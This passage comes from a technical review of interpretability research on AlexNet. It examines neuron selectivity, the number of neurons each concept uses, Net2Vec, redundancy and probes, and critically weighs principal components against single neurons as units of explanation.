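The last column covers only the neurons that at least 80% of the volunteers found interpretable. In conv5 that is about 11 neurons, so the 34.1% is very uncertain. One of the clearest conv5 neurons produced images that everyone recognised as dogs. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the neuron's highest CCMAS was for monitors.

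The 4.3% is the share of conv5 neurons whose generated images show a recognisable object. Many of the others could still have a describable meaning, because the volunteers' training examples taught them to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The earlier study found that people could describe about three quarters of conv5 neurons, but it accepted any kind of description, used a network trained on scenes, and showed people real photographs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

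### Why the output layer is different

For an image of a goldfinch, training raises the value of the goldfinch neuron in fc8 and lowers the other 999 values. Hidden neurons have no such targets, and training changes them in whatever way improves the final scores. A hidden neuron that helps with many categories can be just as useful as one that helps with a single category, because each fc8 neuron can combine evidence from all 4,096 neurons in fc7. Conv5 has only 256 neurons, too few for each of the 1,000 categories to have its own.

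Even fc8 does badly on the strict measure, with a mean top-class selectivity of about 5%. The goldfinch neuron, one of the best, reaches 8.4%. Its selectivity rises to 95.2% after softmax, the final step that turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of the results for all categories, so a category's probability depends on how its score compares with the others for the same image.

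Suppose a goldfinch photograph scores 12 for "goldfinch" and 0 for every other class, while a robin photograph scores 14 for "goldfinch", 20 for "robin" and 0 for every other class. The robin photograph activates the goldfinch neuron more than the goldfinch photograph does. But after softmax, the probability of "goldfinch" is 99.4% for the goldfinch photograph and 0.2% for the robin photograph.

The goldfinch neuron in fc8 has a clear meaning, yet its top-class selectivity is about the same as the best hidden neuron's. A low score on this measure therefore does not by itself show that a neuron has no clear meaning.

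### Neurons that don't follow ImageNet's categories

All of these measures except the volunteers' ratings compare neurons with ImageNet's categories, which are often very specific. A neuron might instead track part of an object, a texture or a group of categories.

A perfect dog detector would output 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. If 100 of 1,000 equally common categories are dog breeds, then for any one breed *m* is 1 and *r* is 99/999, or about 0.10, which gives a CCMAS of 0.82. The top 100 images are a mixture of breeds, so precision is only a few percent, and 99% of the images that activate the neuron are false alarms for any given breed. These scores are close to the averages in fc6 and fc7, except that the detector's precision is somewhat lower.

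But a neuron that responded to 100 unrelated categories would have the same scores, so selectivity for single categories can't distinguish a neuron with a simple but broad meaning from a polysemantic one.

There is some evidence both for neurons that respond to a feature shared by many categories and for neurons that mix concepts. Network Dissection found neurons for wheels and animal muzzles in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, and both features would appear in many categories. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* cites an fc6 neuron for yellow dogs and bathtubs, from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's work on multifaceted feature visualization, as evidence that fc6 neurons in AlexNet often mix concepts. The paper also allows for simpler features, and proposes that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories.

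To show that a neuron with low selectivity is still meaningful, researchers need to identify the feature it responds to and check that this feature predicts both its stronger and weaker responses to new images.

### Explaining weaker responses

Weaker responses account for most of a neuron's effect, at least in ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each of the network's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of prediction error) on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. These totals count changes in either direction, so they may include many small disturbances that neither help nor harm the network much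 overall. Still, a description based on a few dozen top images leaves out most of the neuron's effect.

A neuron's weaker responses can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses are often to dogs and similar animals, which someone would miss by looking only at the images that activate it most.

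Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. A simplified description of neuron 136 might be 3 × snow + 1 × dog, where "snow" and "dog" stand for the probability that each is in the image. This predicts a value of 3 for a ski slope and 1 for a dog indoors. Their method first estimates how likely each concept is to appear in each image, using either existing labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. It then looks for at most ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the neuron's value over its whole range.

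Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions on images that the method hadn't used, by measuring the correlation between each neuron's predicted and actual values. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.38 for weighted sums found with SigLIP. This is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variance in a neuron's values. Errors in the descriptions, or in the model that judges whether a concept is present, may account for part of the remainder, but Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of it is due to neurons having no simple explanation.

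In *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 study with human raters, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues also found low correlations. People usually test a description by judging whether it fits a neuron's top images. The researchers point out that this doesn't check the weaker responses, or whether other images that fit the description excite the neuron. They instead asked people which images contained the described concept, and compared the answers with the neuron's values. Labelling every image would have been too expensive, so they chose 180 per neuron, favouring those likely to affect the correlation most, and corrected for this choice in the calculation.

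They tested 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, using one-concept descriptions. The best method, a one-concept version of the weighted sums, had an average correlation of 0.21 when the researchers combined the human answers with SigLIP's estimates. The other four scored between 0.10 and 0.15. Two of these used large language models to write more detailed descriptions, but did no better than the simpler methods. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, suggests that these descriptions are too specific because they focus on the top images.

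Another way to check a description is to create new images that fit it and see whether they excite the neuron, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes. For neuron 1199 in AlexNet, one could guess that the unknown feature is an orange and black pattern, and test this guess with images of other objects that have the pattern. If these images excited the neuron as strongly as monarchs do, many of its false alarms would be correct detections of a simpler feature.

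## How many neurons does AlexNet use to represent one concept?

Selectivity studies start with a neuron and look for the category it responds to. Researchers have also started with a concept, such as "cat", and counted the neurons needed to recognise it. If AlexNet had a reliable cat neuron, one would be enough. Dozens of neurons usually do better than one, which some researchers take as evidence of a distributed code. But a local code could give the same result, for example if many neurons respond to cats or if each responds to a different part of a cat.

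### Counting neurons for everyday objects

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with boxes around objects of 20 classes. They ran each boxed object through the network and recorded each conv5 neuron's highest value across all positions, which gave 256 numbers per object.

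For each class, they trained a linear classifier and ranked the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five and so on, and scored each classifier by average precision. To calculate this, they sorted all objects by the classifier's output and averaged the precision at each position where a member of the class appeared. If the only three cats come 1st, 2nd and 5th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3, or about 87%.

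The table gives the number of neurons needed to reach 50% and 90% of the score for the whole layer. The last two columns are for a copy of the network that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on PASCAL.

| Class | conv5, 50% | conv5, 90% | fc7, 50% | fc7, 90% | Fine-tuned fc7, 50% | Fine-tuned fc7, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 8 |
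| TV monitor | 2 | 25 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 1 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 7 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 1 | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 6 | 40 | 2 | 27 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 | 2 | 36 | 1 | 7.5 |

In conv5, people are the only class for which a single neuron reaches half of full performance. A typical class needs 10 neurons to reach half and 40, about a sixth of the layer, to reach 90%. The larger counts are approximate because the researchers tested no subset sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100.

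Single neurons do much better in fc7. One neuron reaches half of full performance for 7 of the 20 classes before fine-tuning and for 18 afterwards. Fc7 feeds directly into the neurons that score the classes, so training on these classes may well have made its neurons more specific to them. Even after fine-tuning, most classes need several neurons to reach 90% of full performance.

Half of full performance is also easier to reach for common classes. If 40% of the boxes contained people, a neuron that responded at random would have an average precision of about 40% for people. Agrawal and colleagues therefore plotted a random neuron's precision alongside that of the five best conv5 neurons for each class. They found neurons that resembled grandmother cells for a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, even the best neurons lost precision quickly as they picked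 up more of the objects, and the researchers concluded that most of the code is distributed.

How strongly a neuron responds seems to matter less than whether it responds at all. Replacing every positive value with 1 lowered average precision across the classes from 65.6% to 60.8% for conv5, but only from 74.1% to 73.7% for fc7. A classifier that uses all of fc7 can therefore rely almost entirely on which neurons are active.

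They also compared the 50 most heavily weighted conv5 neurons for each class and found little overlap between classes, which they took as further evidence of a distributed code. But one would expect classes to share neurons in a distributed code. In a different experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, also found little sharing and concluded that each class has a few specialised neurons.

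Lists of 50 are too long to settle this. Twenty lists have 1,000 places for only 256 neurons, so the average neuron is on about four lists, and two lists must share at least 15% of their neurons on average. Choosing neurons at random would give an overlap of 19.5%, so even lists chosen to overlap as little as possible would overlap almost as much as random ones.

### Learning a weight for every neuron

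Net2Vec, a method that Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, extends the comparison to hundreds of concepts. It uses Broden, the labelled images behind Network Dissection, and learns how much each neuron in a layer should count towards a concept. One version of the task is segmentation, which means marking the pixels that show the concept. For each image position, the method calculates

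*p* = σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ · 1[*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ]).

Here *a*ₖ is the value of neuron *k* at that position, and *T*ₖ is the same 0.5% threshold as in Network Dissection. The term 1[*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ] is 1 if the neuron's value exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is the neuron's learned weight. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability that the position belongs to the concept.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a neuron that detects fur, 1.5 for one that detects muzzles, and −3 for one that detects carpets. Where only the fur and muzzle neurons pass their thresholds, the total is 3.5 and the probability of "dog" is 97%. On a fluffy carpet that activates only the fur and carpet neurons, the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. The fur neuron is active in both places, so its activation alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

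The other task, classification, is to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Net2Vec averages each neuron's values over all positions, takes a weighted sum of the averages, adds a constant, and applies σ. Half of the test images contain the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* compares these weighted sums with the best single neuron for each concept in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The weighted sum was better for most concepts, by as much as 0.4 in intersection over union (the overlap score that Network Dissection uses) or 50 percentage points in accuracy. Both methods generally improved from conv1 to conv5. In conv1, the best single neuron for cats, dogs, horses, cows or trains did no better than guessing. Classification got worse in fc6 and fc7, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute partly to the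 difficulty of learning good weights for 4,096 neurons.

In their results, a learned combination of neurons picked out trains better than the best single conv5 neuron did. That neuron, number 96, responded more strongly to 26 images of other things than to any image of a train. Most of the images that best matched the combination showed trains or things that look like them, such as buses.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested how many neurons a concept needs by using only the neurons with the largest weights. On average, classification accuracy stopped improving at about 40 to 50 neurons in every convolutional layer, which is most of the 64 neurons in conv1 but only about an eighth of the 384 in conv3. Similarly, a typical PASCAL class needed 40 conv5 neurons to reach 90% of full performance.

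The number of neurons AlexNet uses for a concept depends on the task. In conv5, segmentation of aeroplanes and sofas improved as more neurons were included, whereas segmentation of cows was best with a small number. Yet cows were among the classes that needed the most conv5 neurons in the PASCAL classification experiment. Telling a cow from other animals probably requires different information from finding its outline in a photograph.

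### Neurons that serve several concepts

A concept that involves many neurons would be weaker evidence of a distributed code if those neurons were used only for that concept. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also counted how many concepts shared the same best neuron. The table uses 682 concepts for segmentation and 1,189 for classification. The averages are the number of concepts each neuron would have if the concepts were spread evenly.

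| Layer | Neurons | Average concepts per neuron (segmentation) | Neurons best for 20 or more | Average concepts per neuron (classification) | Neurons best for 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 10.7 | 10 | 18.6 | 13 |
| conv2 | 192 | 3.6 | 2 | 6.2 | 17 |
| conv3 | 384 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.1 | 10 |
| conv4 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 16 |
| conv5 | 256 | 2.7 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |

Some sharing is unavoidable because there are more concepts than neurons and every concept has a best neuron, even if that neuron is bad. Neuron 1 of conv5 is the best for 22 segmentation concepts, including bookcases, with a score of 0.14, and refrigerators, with a score of 0.005, which means it carries almost no information about refrigerators. Concepts with only a few test images also inflate the classification counts, because a neuron can reach 100% on them by luck.

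By a stricter count, thirteen of the 256 neurons in conv5 scored above 0.15 for at least two concepts on both the training and validation images. One of them, neuron 66, scored 0.21 for sheep, 0.21 for horses and 0.20 for cows. Judging by its best images, it seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

Like the letter units that Roy describes, neuron 66 helps represent several things but may have one plain meaning, "torso of a farm animal". A classifier for sheep would need other neurons to rule out horses and cows, even if neuron 66 detected torsos perfectly. Most of the other 12 neurons also combine similar-looking things, such as dogs and cats, aqueducts and viaducts, or dotted and honeycombed textures. One responds to bicycles, paisley, steering wheels and labyrinths. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it detects circular, swirly patterns that have no everyday name.

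Some neurons may need a more complicated description. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes later work that labels a neuron with a logical combination such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which matches its activity better than a single concept does. But a close match to a long combination is less convincing evidence that a neuron has a simple meaning, because joining concepts with "or" can also describe a neuron that responds to unrelated things.

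### Redundant neurons

Adding a neuron can't make the best weighted sum fit its training images worse, because the new neuron's weight can be zero, but it can make the sum do worse on new images. Segmentation of TV monitors became much worse as Fong and Vedaldi added neurons, and combinations often did worse than single neurons when a concept had few training images or filled only about 1% of the picture. Fong and Vedaldi scored the combinations on images not used to learn the weights, so the gains for most concepts aren't just a result of having more weights to fit.

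But using more neurons can improve accuracy even when the code isn't distributed. Suppose each of 16 neurons has an average value of 4 for cats and 3 for everything else, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. If half of the images show cats, one neuron with a cut-off of 3.5 classifies 69% of them correctly. The average of four neurons varies half as much and gets 84% right, and the average of all 16 gets 98% right. Using all 16 works far better than using one, even though each neuron is a noisy cat detector that can be interpreted on its own.

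The ranking method can also make the counts too high. A linear classifier tends to divide weight among neurons that carry the same information, so the neurons with the largest weights aren't necessarily the smallest set that would classify the concept equally well. Weight also depends on scale, because a neuron whose activations are twice as large needs only half the weight to have the same effect.

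Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched for better sets of neurons. They tried to detect 105 object parts, such as wheels and heads, with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL. They treated every peak in a neuron's map as a detection and trained a correction to fit a box around the part. They then chose neurons whose detections worked well together, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful sets.

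In conv5, the best single neuron had an average precision of 19.0% across the parts. The chosen sets had 19 neurons on average and reached 24.2%. The same number of individually best neurons reached only 18.8%, and all 256 together reached 9.2%, because irrelevant neurons added false detections. The chosen neurons tended to detect the same part in different forms, such as large and small wheels, so they weren't simply noisy copies of one another.

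The improvement from 19.0% to 24.2% may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers evaluated the sets on training images. The improvement also varied between parts. For cows' heads, a set of 34 neurons raised average precision from 24.6% to 41.7%. For people's heads, the search chose only one neuron, which reached 58.2%. The sets did almost as well in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet, averaging 23.2% in conv5.

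### Untrained networks

Classifiers can even extract concepts from an untrained network. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested an untrained AlexNet on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter. A classifier using the last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. In a second set of images, it identified colour perfectly.

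If a classifier needs 40 neurons to recognise a concept in a trained network, the obvious control is to count how many it needs in an untrained one, where the weights are random and no neuron has been trained to represent a concept. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Fong and Vedaldi report this control. They also don't report counts for randomly rotated activations, which would show whether recognising a concept takes fewer neurons than arbitrary directions.

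There is good evidence that training makes objects much easier to recognise from AlexNet's activations. Agrawal and colleagues trained classifiers on all of conv5 at different stages of ImageNet training. Average precision on PASCAL rose from 33.0% after 5,000 training steps, about one pass through ImageNet, to 65.6% after 305,000. The layer therefore gained useful information, but these results don't show whether that information became more or less concentrated in single neurons.

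### Information that AlexNet doesn't use

A classifier trained on a layer is often called a probe. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers train probes separately from the network, so a probe may detect a concept through information that the network doesn't use.

If a probe for "knife" gives weight to 40 neurons, some of them may carry shape information that has little effect on whether AlexNet classifies an image as a knife. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested ImageNet-trained networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. AlexNet classified 41.8% of the images by texture and only 16.4% by shape. Yet Hermann and colleagues could extract more shape information from the later layers of such networks than the networks' classifications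 reflected.

Researchers have to change a network to find out which neurons it relies on. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set the conv5 neurons in their fine-tuned AlexNet to zero one at a time and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. They counted a neuron as important if the drop was more than twice the standard deviation of the drops for all 256 neurons. On average, 9 neurons per class passed this cut-off. That number alone means little, because about 6 of 256 values would pass if they followed a bell curve centred on zero.

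Removing neurons in groups was more informative. With all neurons, the average score for the correct class was 69.2. It fell by 48.6 when the researchers removed the important neurons, and by 28.8 when they removed the roughly 247 others instead. The network therefore depended heavily on a few neurons for each class, but the rest also contributed.

### Concepts made up of simpler features

People use one word for a bicycle, but AlexNet could recognise one using separate neurons for wheels, frames and handlebars. A probe for "bicycle" would then need several neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

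There is some evidence that AlexNet works this way. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed two annotators the ten images of each class that most excited a conv5 neuron, and asked whether the active regions had something in common. For a given class, only about 20% of all neurons had a describable response. Among the neurons that were important for the class, about 40% responded to parts, 4% to background and 30% to other things, such as colours, pieces of a part, or several parts together. Many of the neurons important for bicycles responded to wheels, some to particular sections such as the bottom.

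These descriptions depend on a few strong responses within one class, so they may not hold for the neuron in general. The annotators described one neuron as detecting wheels in car images, legs in cow images and paws in cat images. The researchers suggest these parts could share a feature people don't recognise, but the neuron might equally be polysemantic.

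## Do principal components explain AlexNet better than neurons?

A probe finds a direction for one concept at a time and needs labelled images of that concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and produces a complete set of perpendicular directions based on how all the neurons in a layer vary together. These directions, called principal components (PCs), are ordered by the amount of variance along each.

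Dey and colleagues compared PCs with neurons in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They concluded that neurons are a poor basis because they don't account for AlexNet's distributed code, and they recommended PCs or a similar basis instead. Explanations usually trade completeness for interpretability. Dey and colleagues point out that printing a layer's equation would explain it completely, but most people would learn nothing from it. They argue that describing AlexNet neuron by neuron is both less complete and less interpretable than describing it with PCs.

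### How PCA finds its directions

PCA starts with the activation vectors of many images and subtracts their average. It then calculates the covariance matrix *C*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* shows how far neurons *i* and *j* rise and fall together. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons. The first PC is the direction **v** with the largest variance, **v**ᵀ*C***v**. The second has the largest variance of all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each PC satisfies

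*C***v**ᵢ = λᵢ**v**ᵢ,

which makes it an eigenvector of *C*. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along that PC, so the first *k* PCs explain (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) of the total in a layer of *n* neurons.

If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the first principal component (PC) is (0.71, 0.71) and has a variance of 1.8, which is 90% of the total. The second PC is (0.71, −0.71) and has a variance of 0.2. If both neurons respond to fur, a description of the first PC covers nearly everything the pair does.

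### The experiments on AlexNet

Dey and colleagues randomly sampled ImageNet photographs and took one activation vector from each. In a convolutional layer, the vector came from a single image position. They recorded the values before ReLU, so many were negative. They then ran PCA separately for each layer.

To show what a direction represents, they sampled points along it between its lowest and highest observed values. For each point, they found the image patches whose activation vectors were closest to it. A patch is the part of a photograph that can affect the layer's activations at one position. This gives a row of patches for each direction, from its low end to its high end.

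This method differs from showing the images that excite a neuron most. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the point is (4, 0, 0). A patch with the activation vector (5, 6, 0) excites the first neuron more than a patch with (3, 1, 0). But its distance from the point is 6.1, compared with 1.4 for the other patch, because the second neuron is also very active. The method would choose the patch with (3, 1, 0), which better isolates the effect of the first neuron.

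The researchers then compared the two bases in three ways, starting with explained variance. In fc6, which they call fc1, the first 42 PCs (1% of the layer's PCs) explain 80% of the variance. Reaching the same share with neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance (68% of the layer's neurons).

Next, they removed directions cumulatively, either from highest variance to lowest or the reverse, and measured how often AlexNet's top prediction was right on ImageNet's validation images. In most layers, removing the highest-variance PCs reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons.

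Finally, they tested interpretability with 22 volunteers. For each PC or neuron, the volunteers saw two copies of its row of patches, one in the right order and one shuffled, and chose the copy that changed coherently from left to right. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was higher for PCs than for neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in conv2, fc6 and fc7.

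### PCs always win on explained variance

No experiment could have found that neurons explain more variance than the same number of PCs. Take any *k* perpendicular directions **u**₁ to **u**ₖ. Together they hold a variance of

*w*₁λ₁ + *w*₂λ₂ + … + *w*ₙλₙ, where *w*ᵢ = (**v**ᵢ·**u**₁)² + … + (**v**ᵢ·**u**ₖ)².

Each weight *w*ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to *k*. The total is therefore largest when the *k* largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, as they do for the first *k* PCs. For example, if the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, the total is 6 for the first PC but 3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 4.1 for a direction with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Neurons can match PCs at every *k* only if no two neurons are correlated.

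The same proof applies to any other perpendicular basis for fc6, even one in which every direction stood for one nameable thing. PCs would still need no more directions than that basis to reach 80%, and almost certainly fewer.

PCA can even replace readable directions with less readable ones. Suppose one neuron is 1 when a photograph shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for dogs. One photograph in 11 shows a cat and one in 11 shows a dog. The two neurons have equal variances and a correlation of −0.1, because no photograph shows both animals. The first PC is (0.71, −0.71), or "cat minus dog", and holds 55% of the variance. The second is "cat plus dog" and holds 45%. PCA has mixed two clear neurons to get a first direction that holds five percentage points more of the variance than either neuron alone.

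If the two neurons have equal variances, PCA mixes them just as much when their correlation is weaker. A correlation of −0.01 gives the same two PCs, although the first then accounts for only 50.5% of the variance. How much PCA mixes two neurons depends on how their correlation compares with the difference between their variances, not on whether the mixture is meaningful.

Still, 42 PCs is surprisingly few for a layer of 4,096 neurons. Suppose a layer had one neuron for each of 1,000 equally common categories, and each neuron was 1 for its own category and 0 for the rest. Its variance would be spread evenly over 999 perpendicular directions, so reaching 80% would take 800 PCs or 800 neurons. In fc6, much of the variance must instead come from a few patterns that involve many neurons, which agrees with the finding by Gale and colleagues that its neurons aren't selective for single categories.

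However, those patterns could arise from neurons that are readable but redundant. Suppose ten neurons all respond to cats, and each one's value is the sum of a shared cat signal with variance 1 and its own random noise with variance 0.25. The first PC accounts for 10.25 of the total variance of 12.5, or 82%. Each neuron accounts for 10%, so it takes eight to reach 80%. One PC would describe the responses more compactly than eight neurons, but anyone who examined a single neuron would still correctly conclude that it detects cats.

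### What a random basis would show

Rotating fc6's activations wouldn't change the figure of 42 PCs, because rotation preserves the eigenvalues. Only the figure of 2,782 depends on the neuron axes, and judging whether it is high requires knowing how many directions an arbitrary basis would need.

If all 4,096 neurons had the same variance, 80% would take 3,277 of them. The neurons' variances are therefore somewhat unequal, but the variances along random directions would be unequal too. How unequal depends on the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance:

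PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

If 20 directions shared all the variance equally, PR would be 20. When PR is much smaller than the number of neurons, the variances along random directions have a standard deviation of about √(2/PR) times their mean. These variances are more unequal when PR is low because a few directions hold most of the variance, and some random directions happen to lie closer to those few than others do.

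If the PR of fc6 were 15, for example, the standard deviation would be about 37% of the mean, and a random basis would need roughly 2,700 directions to reach 80% of the variance, about as many as the neurons need. In that case, the comparison between 42 and 2,782 would show that far fewer PCs than arbitrary directions are needed to cover the variance. It wouldn't show that neurons are particularly weak, because they would cover variance about as well as arbitrary directions do.

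Dey and colleagues don't report PR for fc6, so 15 is an assumption. Given their figure of 42 PCs for 80% of the variance, PR can be at most about 42 / 0.8² = 66, which would require the 42 PCs to share their 80% equally and the rest to be spread thinly. Even then, a random basis would need only about 3,050 directions. The neurons of fc6 may therefore be slightly more efficient than random directions, slightly less efficient, or no different.

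A random basis would also be a useful control for the other two comparisons. "Neurons are a poor basis" could mean that PCs are better, or that neurons are no better than arbitrary axes. The experiments support the first reading but don't test the second. The rotation tests by Zhou and colleagues count against the second reading in conv5, so a basis can be unusually easy to interpret whether or not it covers variance unusually efficiently.

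One could also test PCs on activations other than those used to find them, where they have no guaranteed advantage. Chen and Bonner do this in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, using ResNet-50, a deeper ImageNet network than AlexNet. To find which basis best reveals how features develop, they track single neurons and PCs during training. They define the PCs from the fully trained network, so those PCs hold the most variance at the end by construction, but not necessarily at earlier stages. There is still a selection effect, because directions chosen for their high final variance will tend to be ones whose variance grew. Comparing the PCs with random directions that ended up with similar variance would help separate this effect from a real advantage.

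### What removing directions adds

The drop in accuracy that Dey and colleagues found is evidence that AlexNet uses its high-variance PCs. This is stronger evidence for PCs than explained variance alone, because a high-variance direction may have no effect on later layers.

But the comparison with neurons is uneven, because removing the first 42 PCs of fc6 removes 80% of the variance. If the 2,782 highest-variance neurons all had the same variance, removing 42 of them would remove only 1.2%. The true figure is probably higher because their variances differ, but it is likely to be far below 80%. Removing more variance would probably lower accuracy more. Plotting accuracy against the share of variance removed, rather than the number of directions, would show whether removing PCs lowers accuracy more than removing neurons does for the same loss of variance.

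Redundancy also favours PCs here. Removing one of the ten noisy cat neurons would barely affect a classifier, whereas removing the first PC subtracts the shared signal from all ten at once. PCs would win this comparison easily even though the code consisted entirely of cat neurons. (Experiments that remove single neurons from AlexNet come in the next section.)

Accuracy can also drop because the network receives activations unlike any in its training. If two neurons always have nearly equal values, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5), removing the first PC leaves a vector close to (0, 0) for every input. If later layers never received such vectors during training, their response may have little to do with what the PC represented.

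Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) examined the link between PCs and completeness in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They call a set of concepts complete if the values along the concepts' directions are enough to recover the network's accuracy. Suppose a network is right 60% of the time, guessing is right 10%, and the best prediction from the concept values is right 50%. The completeness score is then (50 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.8.

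Yeh and colleagues prove that the first principal components maximise a related score based on squared errors, but only under strict assumptions. One is that the rest of the network preserves distances, so that any two activation vectors are as far apart as the outputs they produce. They note that this does not hold in general, and that when it fails, the directions with the smallest reconstruction error in a layer may not give the most accurate predictions.

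ReLU alone breaks this assumption in AlexNet. Suppose one neuron's total is −9 for half of the images and −1 for the other half, while a second, uncorrelated neuron's total is 0 or 2 equally often. Their variances are 16 and 1, so the first PC is the first neuron and holds 94% of the variance. ReLU then turns both −9 and −1 into zero, so none of that variance reaches the next layer. Dey and colleagues measured activations before ReLU, so their results may include some variance that ReLU removes. Gale and colleagues found that neurons in fc6 and fc7 output zero for many images, so the amount could be substantial in those layers. Repeating the calculation after ReLU would show how much this affects the results.

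### Neurons carry information about one another

Explained variance counts only a neuron's own variance, but if neurons are correlated, the value of one also helps predict the others. In the example of the ten cat neurons, any two have a correlation of 0.8, so one neuron predicts 0.8² = 64% of the variance of each of the other nine. Including its own variance, it predicts (1 + 9 × 0.64) / 10, or 68%, of the layer's total, compared with 10% by the usual measure. The first PC explains 82%, which is still more than the single neuron, but the gap is much smaller.

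The 2,782 neurons of fc6 are the number needed if we ignore how well each neuron's activity predicts the others'. Far fewer could probably predict 80% of the layer's variance, because its activity is so highly correlated.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with probes in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained linear classifiers on randomly chosen neurons from the last hidden layer of networks including an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. With 20% of the neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was within 5% of that with the whole layer. They call this diffused redundancy because the same information is spread over many neurons. Once *k* was large enough, *k* random neurons did about as well as the first *k* PCs.

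These results suggest that explained variance is a poor guide to usefulness, since a set of neurons can hold a small share of a layer's variance and still carry most of the information needed for a task. They don't favour single neurons as units of explanation, though. If almost any large enough set of neurons works, then no particular neuron is essential, and a classifier can succeed without any of its inputs having a clear meaning. The results also come from networks other than AlexNet, and from classification tasks those networks weren't originally trained on.

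### What the shuffling task measures

PCA picks the directions that explain the most variance, so comparing explained variance favours PCs, and the ablation comparison probably favours them for the same reason. The volunteers' results are stronger evidence because PCA doesn't require PCs to look coherent to people. The volunteers' task also covers the whole range of values along a direction, whereas most tests of neurons use only the images that activate them most.

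However, the volunteers only had to recognise which copy of a row of patches was in order, not say what the row showed. This is easy if the patches go from dark to bright, or if dogs gradually give way to cars. The "cat minus dog" direction would do well, because its row has dogs at one end, cats at the other and neither in between. It might even beat the "cat" neuron, whose row has cats at only one end. A direction can therefore score higher on this task because it combines two concepts, even though combining concepts is one of the things that makes neurons hard to interpret.

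The low end of a neuron's row is a particular problem. The researchers used values from before ReLU, so the row includes points where the neuron's total is negative. ReLU turns all of these totals into zero, so their order doesn't affect the rest of AlexNet. For a neuron that detects cats, the images without cats can therefore be in any order, and a large part of the row may look random. PCs also have negative values, but both ends of a PC can affect the next layer. Moving along "cat minus dog" raises the cat neuron in one direction and the dog neuron in the other.

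The researchers' method of choosing patches may also favour high-variance directions. They matched a patch's whole activation vector to a point on the direction, so activity in the other 4,095 directions of fc6 counted too. Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and the first PC accounts for 10% of the total variance, or about 410. A neuron's row might run from −3 to 3, so the neuron would contribute at most 6² = 36 to the squared distance between a patch and a point. The PC's row would run from about −60 to 60, so the PC could contribute up to 120² = 14,400. All the other directions together contribute about 4,000 for a typical patch, with wide variation between patches.

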